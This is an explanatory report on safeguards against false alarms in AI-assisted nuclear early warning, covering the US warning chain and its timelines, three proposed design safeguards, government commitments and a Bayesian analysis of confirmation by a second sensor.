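# Safeguards against false alarms in AI-assisted early warning: more time, benign explanations and independent confirmation

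## How a missile warning reaches a decision, and where AI enters

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers and people that detect a possible attack and report it to those who decide on a response. In the nuclear case, the main danger is an attack by ballistic missiles, which burn their engines for a few minutes, coast through space and reach another continent in about half an hour. The system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack when there is none, or miss a real attack by failing to report it in time for decision-makers to act. AI that supports early warning could guard against false alarms by holding back escalation while the data are ambiguous, showing harmless explanations beside the threatening one, and requiring confirmation from an independent source. How much these safeguards can achieve depends on the minutes available and on the existing warning procedure.

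Nearly all the public detail about that procedure concerns the United States. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe nuclear command systems as opaque and very different from state to state. Hart and Goldwater (1980) give the fullest description of the American chain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written for the Senate Armed Services Committee. A newer source is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces. Strategic Command released a redacted version in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes the instruction at length but cautions that newer rules may have replaced it.

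### The clock

Satellites give the first warning. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch, during a boost phase of four to seven minutes. The data go immediately to several command posts, including Strategic Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) estimates that a missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, so about 29 minutes remain after detection. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might take half as long, which leaves about 14 minutes.

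Ground radars detect a missile later, because it must first rise above their horizon. Hart and Goldwater expected coastal radars to pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars to pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of impact, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, so half the flight was over by the time they gave warning.

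If the aim is to launch missiles before the attack destroys them in their silos, the time for a decision also runs out before the warheads land. A RAND figure from 1975, in a later collection from the National Security Archive (2019), allows about seven minutes after a decision for US Minuteman missiles to reach high altitude. Subtracting seven minutes from 15 leaves about eight for crews to assess the radar data, senior officers to confer, and the president to hear the options and choose. This estimate is rough because its inputs come from different decades, but it agrees with analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service, who give the president less than 10 minutes. The decision window is the time from when a warning reaches a decision-maker to the last moment that person can order a response.

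The president has only ten minutes to decide because of the option to launch on warning, which means retaliating on the strength of sensor reports before any warhead has landed. US planners also speak of "launch under attack", which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, describes as firing US land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they reach their targets. Nothing obliges a president to launch this early. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the present posture point out that US forces can survive a first strike. The Institute for Defense Analyses notes that a president can always go on gathering information, though in some circumstances this would make the situation worse. The ten-minute limit therefore applies only to launching before the warheads land, and a president willing to absorb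 the first strike has longer.

### The three conferences

Command posts stand between the sensors and the president. They confer whenever the data suggest a threat or are ambiguous, meaning that the data fit both an attack and at least one harmless cause. Ambiguous data are routine because the satellite system identifies a missile by comparing its infrared signature with those from earlier launches, and Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A detector set to ignore all of these phenomena would also miss some missiles, so the detectors are kept sensitive and people sort the results in conferences of increasing seniority. The counts below, from Hart and Goldwater, cover January 1979 to June 1980.

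| Conference | Who takes part | What prompts it | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | A sign of a threat, or ambiguous data | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD's commander judges a threat possible | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | The threat persists | None, then or earlier |

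One officer, NORAD's commander, decides whether a display conference leads to a threat assessment conference. The commander closes the display conference by judging whether the available data, taken together, show a threat to North America or the absence of one. *Defensive Watch*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985, described how the Pentagon command center opened the conference while NORAD's command director called sensor sites around the world. The command director then told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat.

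A missile's projected path can be enough to escalate a warning. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's projected impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, according to a declassified record at the National Security Archive.

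Participants in a threat assessment conference also direct the first steps to help bombers and command aircraft survive. Convening one is therefore already a form of escalation, which covers any step up in response, from calling a higher-level conference to ordering a strike. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm, and the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

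The president joins the highest-level conference. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes an emergency conference in which the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers present the details and an assessment of the possible attack to the president, who alone decides. The names of the lower conferences have probably changed since 1980, as the 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

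The old counts are still useful as a rough guide to the base rate, which is how probable an attack is before anyone considers the sensor report. None of the 147 possible threats turned out to be an attack. Sensors also detect many real missiles that are aimed at someone else, or at nothing. Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. An officer who knows only that a satellite has detected a missile therefore knows very little about whether the United States is under attack.

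### Confirmation by two physical effects

Dual phenomenology means confirming a missile attack through two different physical effects, usually the infrared light from the engines and the missile's radar echo. Solar glare can resemble an engine plume in infrared satellite data, but it produces no radar echo. Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology a fundamental design feature of the warning system and valued it most as a cross-check on ambiguous data.

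The 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, divides the work into three stages. Crews and sensors detect an event against background noise such as the aurora, determine whether it threatens US interests, and notify the command centers of the result. A system that never raised a false alarm would have to miss some attacks. Strategic Command's planners could adjust how many anomalous reports the system produces, but they conceded that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

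The instruction treats two-source confirmation as a matter of coverage. Strategic Command rates the infrared and radar systems separately by the share of the threat area each covers, and the best rating, "green", starts at 75 percent. Two green systems could therefore each leave a quarter of the area uncovered. If those gaps did not overlap, only half the area would be covered by both.

The principle is still in force. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Operations Command directive for the Space Force units that run the sensors, states that satellite outputs cannot by themselves provide unambiguous strategic warning, and similar wording from the same command extends the rule to radar data. It is less clear how strictly the rule applies to the early steps. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that an alert in the US system requires detection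 by at least two independent sensors. This is hard to reconcile with Hart and Goldwater's account, in which satellites alone start the process and duty officers confer over data that are only ambiguous. On 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines although no sensor had reported anything. Most likely, the two-source rule applies to the judgment that an attack is real, and the first precautions can be taken before that judgment is made.

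A second report is independent confirmation only if its errors do not share causes with those of the first. Satellites and radars rely on different physics, but their data may pass through the same computers and communication lines on the way to a command post. The chip that failed in 1980 was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts, downstream of both kinds of sensor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The error came to light because the command posts could compare NORAD's message with data that came straight from some of the sensors.

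War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes a different pairing, an infrared track followed by the flash of a nuclear explosion at its end, which dedicated detectors pick up. This is excellent evidence, but it arrives only after a weapon has gone off, so it cannot support launch on warning, which by definition comes earlier.

Shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad arrive so quickly that the instruction allows more false reports in exchange for speed, an approach called "assured" warning. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one, which can remove the check just when a false report would do the most harm.

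### What AI does now, and what is only planned

Software has been part of this chain for decades. Saltini and colleagues list programs that merge raw sensor feeds and characterise a possible threat, and others that lay out options for commanders. These are decision-support systems, which sort, interpret or recommend while a person decides. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls today's warning systems semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting them. There is little public evidence that this software uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples.

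The best-documented use of AI is a filter for false tracks, which the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses machine learning to estimate whether an object is a missile, based on its speed, shape and altitude. Agahi treats the filter's success as an open question.

She also suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures. The satellite system was already doing this in 1980, but a trained model might do it better and might separate more of the harmless heat sources from the dangerous ones. However, a matching signature establishes only that a missile of some type has taken off, not where it is going or why somebody fired it.

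Agahi also proposes software that recognises a faulty sensor by looking for unusual patterns in its readings. Technical faults have caused false alarms, but a program that monitored only sensor readings would have missed the 1980 chip fault, because the sensors were working properly. NORAD responded to that fault by adding programs that traced each message through the system and checked that the output matched the input.

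The most ambitious plans are for fusion, which merges many sources into one picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools should identify threats among closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded. This is a request for a prototype, with bids due on 24 September, so no one relies on the system yet. The request covers space and missile threats in general. The Military Times report does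 not mention nuclear warning, and it describes pressure on air-defence crews short of interceptors.

Two features of the request would still matter for nuclear warning if such tools spread there. It calls for software that issues alerts with confidence scores, and it leaves the degree of human checking open by allowing "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". Even with an analyst present, a confidence score can encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over contradicting evidence. A single alert fused from several sources can also hide whether they agreed or one outweighed the rest.

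Faster processing would also save less time than the five-second target suggests. Su and colleagues mention the hope that it will give decision-makers more time to respond. It can shorten the sorting and cross-checking, but it cannot shorten the wait for a missile to come over a radar's horizon, which takes up a large part of the half hour.

Beyond these cases, the public record consists mostly of stated intentions and inference. The Pentagon is replacing many parts of a nuclear command network that some estimates put at 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to that modernisation and that humans would still make the final decision on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues conclude from remarks like these that the integration of advanced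 AI is very probably under way. They acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they inferred this from separate pieces of evidence. That evidence includes a naval data link whose manufacturer makes no mention of AI, and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic had their models tested with US nuclear laboratories or the agencies that oversee them. Such testing is far removed from the work of a warning center.

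Secrecy covers how well the warning system performs, as well as its equipment. In the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command blacked out the ten measures it uses to grade warning of regional missile attacks and part of the rules for working through a catastrophic failure. Hayes could not find a current public count of the events that crews detect and dismiss each day, and the figures he reproduces for comparison come from a 1985 thesis.

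## The three safeguards as system design

Much about the real systems is secret, so outsiders cannot check which of the three safeguards they already contain. Outsiders can still work out what each safeguard would require of a designer. The published proposals are short, often a few sentences, and do not specify most of the engineering. The detailed rules below are one way to fill the gaps, and the alarm used to test them is invented.

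### More time

For a missile launched from Russian territory, the satellite report comes at about minute 1, early-warning radars provide no information until about minute 15, and the order to launch US missiles must go out by about minute 23. The decision window therefore lasts at most 22 minutes.

Messmer (2025) argued in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, that AI can recognise patterns faster than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Suppose duty officers need three minutes to sort a satellite report and software needs five seconds. The president could then hear of the reported launch almost three minutes sooner, but would still have only that one satellite report to consider during the extra time.

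Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, expected AI to bring only incremental gains in speed because the American system was already highly automated. He put missile flight times at eight to 35 minutes. On an eight-minute flight, the satellite alert and the last launch order would fall in the same minute, and faster processing could not create a window between them. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a blog post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also wanted AI to create time, but warned that states might use faster warning to speed up their own responses, which would cancel the gain.

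Moving the deadline back depends mostly on policy and forces. Leaders can wait past minute 23 only if enough weapons would survive a first strike and orders could still reach them. AI could help a little with delivering the orders. In a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, suggested that AI could rebuild message routes to nuclear forces after an attack disrupts communications. Leaders who trust those routes have less reason to give an order early. AI could also bring the deadline forward. The Federation warned that an attacker might use it to find and destroy hidden weapons, which would press the other side to use its weapons before losing them.

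A hold rule bars the software from escalating, or recommending escalation, until the evidence meets a standard that people set in peacetime. The window still opens and closes at the same times. In the American chain, the obvious places for such standards are the steps from one conference to the next. Software could open a conference of duty officers on one satellite report, since American posts were already holding about seven such conferences a day in 1979 and 1980. It could recommend calling in senior officers only after two sources that rely on different physics had both reported a threat, and it could never recommend a strike.

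The hold should apply to the software's recommendations and never to the data, because officers who cannot see a satellite report may miss a real attack. Officers should still be able to escalate on their own judgment, and the software should record the evidence they had at the time. When the deadline approaches and nothing has confirmed the alarm, the software should show the minutes left and the word "unconfirmed" rather than escalate by default. No single person should be able to lower the standard in a crisis, which the 2011 US instruction for regional missile warnings allows a site commander to do.

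In June 1980 a false alarm from a faulty chip was enough to send a command aircraft into the air. Precautions therefore need their own rule, based on how likely an opponent is to notice them. Software could wake staff and test communication lines on a single report, since these steps would probably go unnoticed, but an officer should give any order for aircraft to take off, which an opponent might well see.

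One panelist supported delay at the roundtable for which Long wrote his paper, which the Federation of American Scientists held on 10 February 2026 with more than 60 specialists. The panelist argued that responding slowly, or "decision latency", can itself calm a confrontation, because diplomacy and other human channels work slowly and with restraint. This argument had no data behind it. It also fits a crisis that lasts for days better than a missile flight, since diplomats can do little in the eight minutes between the first radar report and the last launch order.

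The Federation made recommendations that apply more directly to software. It advised the government to avoid designs that "automatically compress deliberation in crises". It also proposed "firebreaks", so that a tool approved for support work could not gradually take on a decision role without new review, testing and authorisation. A hold rule needs the same protection, because its standard of evidence is in practice a software setting that somebody can change.

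### Benign explanations

Extra minutes are useful only if people spend them testing the alarm. Sankaran proposed an algorithm that would generate arguments that an alert is false. Engineers would train it on earlier false alerts, and it would check an alert from several angles besides the technical one. In Sankaran's account, individuals have prevented accidental nuclear war by offering another explanation when the technology indicated an attack. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who complained that the warning system leaves decision-makers to simply endorse the sensor readings.

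The training data are the weak point. A program trained only on false alarms can get a perfect score by calling every alarm false. Test launches can train it to recognize a missile, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear attack. Messmer and Higgins both call this shortage a problem for warning AI in general, and Messmer adds that peacetime data may differ from crisis data.

An algorithm designed to produce only benign explanations would also produce them during a real attack. Those explanations are informative to officers only if evidence could rule them out. A safer design would instead use a table of specific causes, including an attack, and list for each an observation that could rule it out. Engineers could write many of the entries from physics and maintenance records, without training a model on very rare events.

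The table has to show how well each cause fits the data, meaning how often that cause would produce these readings. This differs from how probable the cause is. An attack will nearly always fit well because engineers built the sensors to respond to missiles, so software that ranked causes by fit alone would put the attack first almost every time. The display should therefore also show how often each harmless cause occurs in that place and season, where records exist.

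If one satellite reported five launches from a missile field, the display might look like this a few seconds later:

| Possible cause | What fits | What does not fit | What would settle it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with five missiles | Heat of the right brightness over a known missile field | Very few missiles for a first strike; no other sensor reports them | Radar echoes on the predicted paths, from minute 15 |
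| Sunlight on high cloud | Low sun, and high cloud over the field | Five distinct points instead of one patch | A view from a satellite at another angle, minute 3 |
| Fault in the satellite or its software | Only one satellite reports heat | The satellite passes its self-test | A replay of the raw data on a separate computer, minute 4 |
| Exercise data on the live line | Launches at regular intervals | No exercise on the schedule | A call to the ground station, minute 3 |
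| Test launches | Heat of the right brightness | No advance notice | The projected paths once the engines stop, by about minute 7 |
| Something else | Unknown | Unknown | Any second source |

The last row is there because no list of causes is complete. Without it, officers who had ruled out every harmless cause on the list might conclude by elimination that the attack was real.

The table's usefulness depends on when people see it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a tendency for leaders to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, which they might correct if they had hours for discussion. If that is right, the harmless causes have to appear together with the alarm, because people who see them five minutes later will already have formed a view.

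The table should also leave out advice. Long describes a scale of decision aids, from the president's paper binder of nuclear options through searchable screens to software that recommends a course of action. He thinks each step along this scale probably adds risk. A table of causes and tests is far from software that recommends action, but adding a line such as "recommended response: none" would bring it closer.

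Long suggests adding intelligence about an opponent's readiness to the assessment. This could help in normal times, but during a crisis the opponent's forces will probably be on alert for reasons other than a planned attack. The evidence for an attack would then look stronger just when a false alarm is most dangerous. The display should show this intelligence separately from the sensor data so that officers can judge how much weight to give it.

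### Independent confirmation

To make a second source independent of the first, a designer has to separate their physics, hardware, software, training data and operators. Infrared and radar sensors already use different physics. The hardware has to be separate all the way through the computers and lines that carry the results, where the 1980 chip failed. Different teams should write the software, because two copies of the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. Any machine-learning models should learn from different data. Each crew of operators should report before seeing the other's verdict, because otherwise one crew's mistake may lead the other to repeat it.

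Higgins's main technical proposal was to use several algorithms that learn from different data sets, so that bad data in one set would be less likely to mislead them all. This is sensible but covers only one of the five separations. Two such models that read the same satellite feed could both mistake the same glare for an engine plume. Neither would have learned from a real attack, since no data set includes one. The second model is a useful check on the first, but it adds no new observation of the sky. Higgins separately asked that decision-makers always be able to check AI conclusions against other independent sources, which comes closer to what confirmation requires.

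He also wants warning systems to keep working without AI in case it fails or becomes unavailable. The strongest version would run the older processing alongside the AI all the time, on separate computers. Officers would then see every disagreement between the two, and crews would stay in practice with the older system. If it started up only after the AI failed, crews would have to relearn it in an emergency.

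Long is less worried about merging sources. He expects AI to speed up assessment by combining infrared, radar and historical data, and he calls the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk in today's semi-automated process. He gives no figures, and the comparison depends on what the officers see. Because a merged score can hide disagreement between sources, the system should show the separate reports first and never count the merged result as another source.

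The rules must also cover cases where the second source is inconclusive. Each source should continuously send a signal that it is working and a map of its current coverage. The software can then use the satellite's data to estimate when a given radar should detect the missiles.

| State of the second source | What it means | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Working, but too early to see anything | No evidence either way | Keeps the hold and shows when detection becomes possible |
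| Working, but blind to that path | No evidence either way | Keeps the hold and names another source that covers the path |
| Working, with a clear view, and sees nothing when it should | Strong evidence against the alarm | Marks the alarm "contradicted" and continues to watch |
| Not sending its working signal | A fault, jamming or damage | Keeps the hold, raises a separate alert about the source, and leaves the judgment to officers |
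| Reports late | A slow line, or a different object | Matches the report by time of observation, not time of arrival |
| Reports one object where the satellite counted five | At least one source is wrong | Shows both reports side by side, without an average |
| Matches in number, path and time | Independent confirmation | Lifts the hold and recommends a senior conference |

A radar that has stopped working is the hardest case. If losing its signal lifted the hold, a power cut could help turn a false alarm into an emergency. But if the hold stayed in place and nobody could override it, an attacker could delay the response by cutting a cable. No automatic rule handles both situations well, so in the table officers decide this case. Requiring two sources also raises the overall risk of missing an attack, by an amount that depends on how reliable and independent the sources are.

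### One alarm in two systems

Suppose one satellite reports five launches from a Russian missile field, but it has actually detected low sunlight reflecting off high cloud. This resembles a Soviet false alarm in September 1983. According to Messmer, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that alarm partly because the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and partly because the warning system was new.

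In a system without the safeguards, software scores the satellite data within seconds and issues an alert for five missiles with 94 percent confidence. That score measures only how closely the detected heat resembles an engine plume. A second algorithm processes the same satellite feed and produces the same result, so the screen shows two sources. At minute 2, the software recommends a senior conference. The officers have no other information to weigh against the score, so they convene the conference, and bomber crews start their engines.

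The president joins at minute 5 and hears the options for a strike. For the next ten minutes, everyone discusses the output of one sensor. From minute 15 the radars could detect missiles, but they detect none. The software has no rule for this case, so the alert and its score stay on the screen. Somebody has to notice that the radars have found nothing and say so during the last eight minutes. The president may well decide to wait. People have made every decision, so this system already has human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

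In a system with all three safeguards, the same data reach the duty officers at minute 1, labelled as coming from one source and accompanied by the table of causes. The software opens their conference but can take no further action. At minute 3, a satellite at another angle has a clear view of the field and detects no heat. The officers now have good reason to doubt the attack, although both satellites rely on infrared. At minute 4, a replay of the raw data on a separate computer shows the same five bright points, which makes a processing fault unlikely and leaves sunlight as the best explanation.

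The officers keep the conference open. By minute 17, working radars with a clear view have detected nothing on any of the predicted paths. The software marks the alarm as contradicted, and the officers close the conference. The bombers have stayed on the ground, and the president has not had to make a decision.

The same rules would cause delays in a real attack. The second satellite would detect the heat at minute 3, but the software would withhold its recommendation until the radar echoes came in at about minute 15. Unless an officer overrode it, the president would have at most eight minutes before the last chance to order a launch, compared with 18 in the system without safeguards. A designer could recover some of that time by allowing detections from two satellites with separate hardware and software to justify a senior conference, and requiring radar confirmation only before the software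 recommends calling the president. This would lead to more senior conferences over natural events that trigger false detections on both satellites.

### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly committed to human control, which even the system without safeguards had. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the quoted words cover only who decides, so AI could still supply all the evidence for the decision. According to AI Frontiers' commentary, the agreement came easily because neither leader would ever have considered giving the decision away.

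France and the United Kingdom have made a broader promise to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" plausibly covers early warning, but one officer watching one merged score would probably satisfy the promise.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, has two parts. In the first, Congress expresses the opinion that AI offers opportunities to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and strategic communications, and asks for particular care. In the second, it declares a policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through how weapons systems function, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires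 "positive human actions".

Validation of messages concerns orders going out to the forces, so it does not cover independent confirmation of an attack, which concerns incoming warnings. On a generous reading, the "nuclear safeguards" could include the existing two-source practice, though Congress did not list it. The section also sets no test, deadline or reporting duty. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure ensures AI will strengthen human decision-making, but the wording supports only a weaker conclusion.

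In the preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states express concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows" and that automation biases could contribute to misleading outputs. The operative paragraphs contain no remedy for either problem. In them, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use autonomously.

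General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed this one or abstained. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against. France and Britain therefore rejected a text that quotes their own promise with approval. American delegates had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook.

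Later American legislation has added little on early warning. The defence act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But the overview of the act's nuclear provisions in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* includes nothing on AI in warning or command. An overview can leave out a minor provision, so this is weaker evidence than the act's text.

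The fiscal 2027 draft goes further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control of autonomous weapons and military AI, realistic testing, and a central record of failures and near misses. Manual control resembles Higgins's system that works without AI, and a record of near misses could supply entries for a table of benign explanations. The Association's account includes no requirement for a hold on escalation, a display of harmless causes or a second source. The rules are mainly about the use of force, so they may not cover software that only interprets sensor data.

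These rules are not yet law. The House passed its own version of the act on 22 July, a week after the Senate stalled over a vote to begin debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

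A fail-safe review could examine the warning system. Such a review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of these reviews, designed with AI in mind, in every country with nuclear weapons. The organisation considers human control insufficient, because it is unclear what control means when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them. Its definition of a review does not require any of the three safeguards, but reviewers could still test for them, for instance by feeding a false single-satellite alarm into an isolated copy of the system and recording how far the alarm escalates.

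Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on a ceiling for the risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10,000,000 per year, and leave each state free to choose how to stay below it. The proposal is modelled on civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the US regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. An engineer would start with an error, such as an AI system reporting a threat that does not exist, and map what could happen next. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might catch the mistake by checking the original sensor readings. The risk from each error is the chance that every check fails. If the total risk across all such errors exceeded the ceiling, the state would have to change the design.

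On this view, a law requiring all three safeguards could still create a false sense of security, because a system might have all of them and still be too dangerous. Saltini and Pan concede that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They would also keep backup layers that are very unlikely to fail together. For a warning system, any estimate of the risk depends on how often the second source repeats the first one's mistake.

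## What probability models say about a second source

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can give the change in the probability that an alarm is real when a second source reports. The calculation uses the base rate of attacks, p, and the sensor's detection rate, d, and false-alarm rate, f. The detection rate is the chance that the sensor reports an attack when there is one. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it reports an attack when there is none.

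A sensor can raise an alarm because it detects a real attack, which has probability p × d, or because it errs when there is no attack, which has probability (1 − p) × f. The probability that an alarm means an attack is the share of real attacks among all alarms:

P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

### One alarm, then two

The figures in this example are illustrative because the real values are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000.

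- Attack and alarm: 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099
- No attack, but an alarm: 0.999999 × 0.001 = 0.000999999
- Probability of an attack: 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.000999999) = 0.00099, or about 0.1 percent

At these rates, an attack occurs about once every 114 years, while the sensor raises about nine false alarms a year, so officers would hear roughly 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and is fully independent of it, and both raise an alarm in the same hour.

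- Attack and two alarms: 0.000001 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.00000098
- No attack, but two alarms: 0.999999 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Probability of an attack: 0.00000098 ÷ (0.00000098 + 0.000001) = 0.495, or about 50 percent

Two false alarms coincide about once in 114 years, which is also how often an attack comes, so a double alarm has about a 50 percent chance of being real, compared with 0.1 percent for a single alarm. This improvement depends entirely on the two sensors being independent.

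Suppose instead that a twentieth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other sensor.

- No attack, and a shared cause triggers both: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005
- No attack, and two separate errors coincide: 0.00095 × 0.00095 = 0.0000009
- Probability of an attack: 0.00000098 ÷ (0.00000098 + 0.00005 + 0.0000009) = 0.019, or about 2 percent

The two sensors now give a false alarm together about once every two years. Nearly all of these double false alarms have a shared cause, even though 95 percent of each sensor's false alarms still come from causes that affect only that sensor.

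| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 2% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.5% |
| All | 0.1% |

The base rate matters just as much. If a severe crisis raised it to one in 1,000, the probability of an attack would be about 50 percent after a single alarm and 95 percent after two alarms with the one-in-20 overlap. Nobody can measure the base rate, because there is no record of nuclear missile attacks to count.

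### Common causes

Engineers reduce common-cause failures by separating equipment, but some shared causes lie outside the equipment. A research rocket or test missile has a hot engine and a solid body, so infrared satellites and radars will both correctly detect it. Together they can confirm that a missile is flying, but its path is the only evidence they provide of why somebody fired it.

A single input inside the system can imitate many sources at once. *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how a training tape loaded by mistake into a US warning computer simulated all the signals of a massive Soviet strike. Every display fed by that computer would have shown the same attack. Officers found the mistake by looking at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

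In the example, a third alarm from a sensor exposed to the same common cause would leave the probability of an attack at about 2 percent. A third alarm from a fully independent sensor would raise it to 95 percent. Officers with only two alarms can also check for the common cause itself, for instance with raw data that has not passed through the shared computer. If they rule it out, the probability rises from 2 percent to 52 percent. A display of benign explanations could therefore help most by listing first the causes that would trigger false alarms in both sensors.

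A second source's silence is much more reliable evidence than its agreement. When one sensor raises an alarm and a second, working and with a clear view, detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about one in 100,000. Shared causes of false alarms barely change this figure, because they would have triggered both sensors. The calculation assumes that an attacker has not blinded the second sensor.

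Designers seldom know how large the overlap is. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) addresses this kind of problem. It treats probability as a degree of belief and discusses how to handle uncertainty about the error rates themselves, which may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

Suppose the engineers in the example are 90 percent sure that the sensors are fully independent and otherwise expect the one-in-20 overlap. The probability that a double alarm is real is then 14 percent, so a modest doubt about independence removes most of the benefit of confirmation. A weighted average of the figures for independent sensors (50 percent) and overlapping sensors (2 percent) would give about 45 percent. That is too high because a double alarm is far more likely if the sensors share a cause, so the alarm is evidence that they do.

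### Rules for combining sources

Requiring both sensors to agree makes the system miss more real attacks. The chance of catching an attack becomes the product of the two detection rates, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, so the system misses one attack in 50 instead of one in 100. If each sensor detects 90 percent of attacks, the system catches 81 percent. Multiplying the rates assumes that the sensors miss attacks independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, requiring agreement adds fewer misses.

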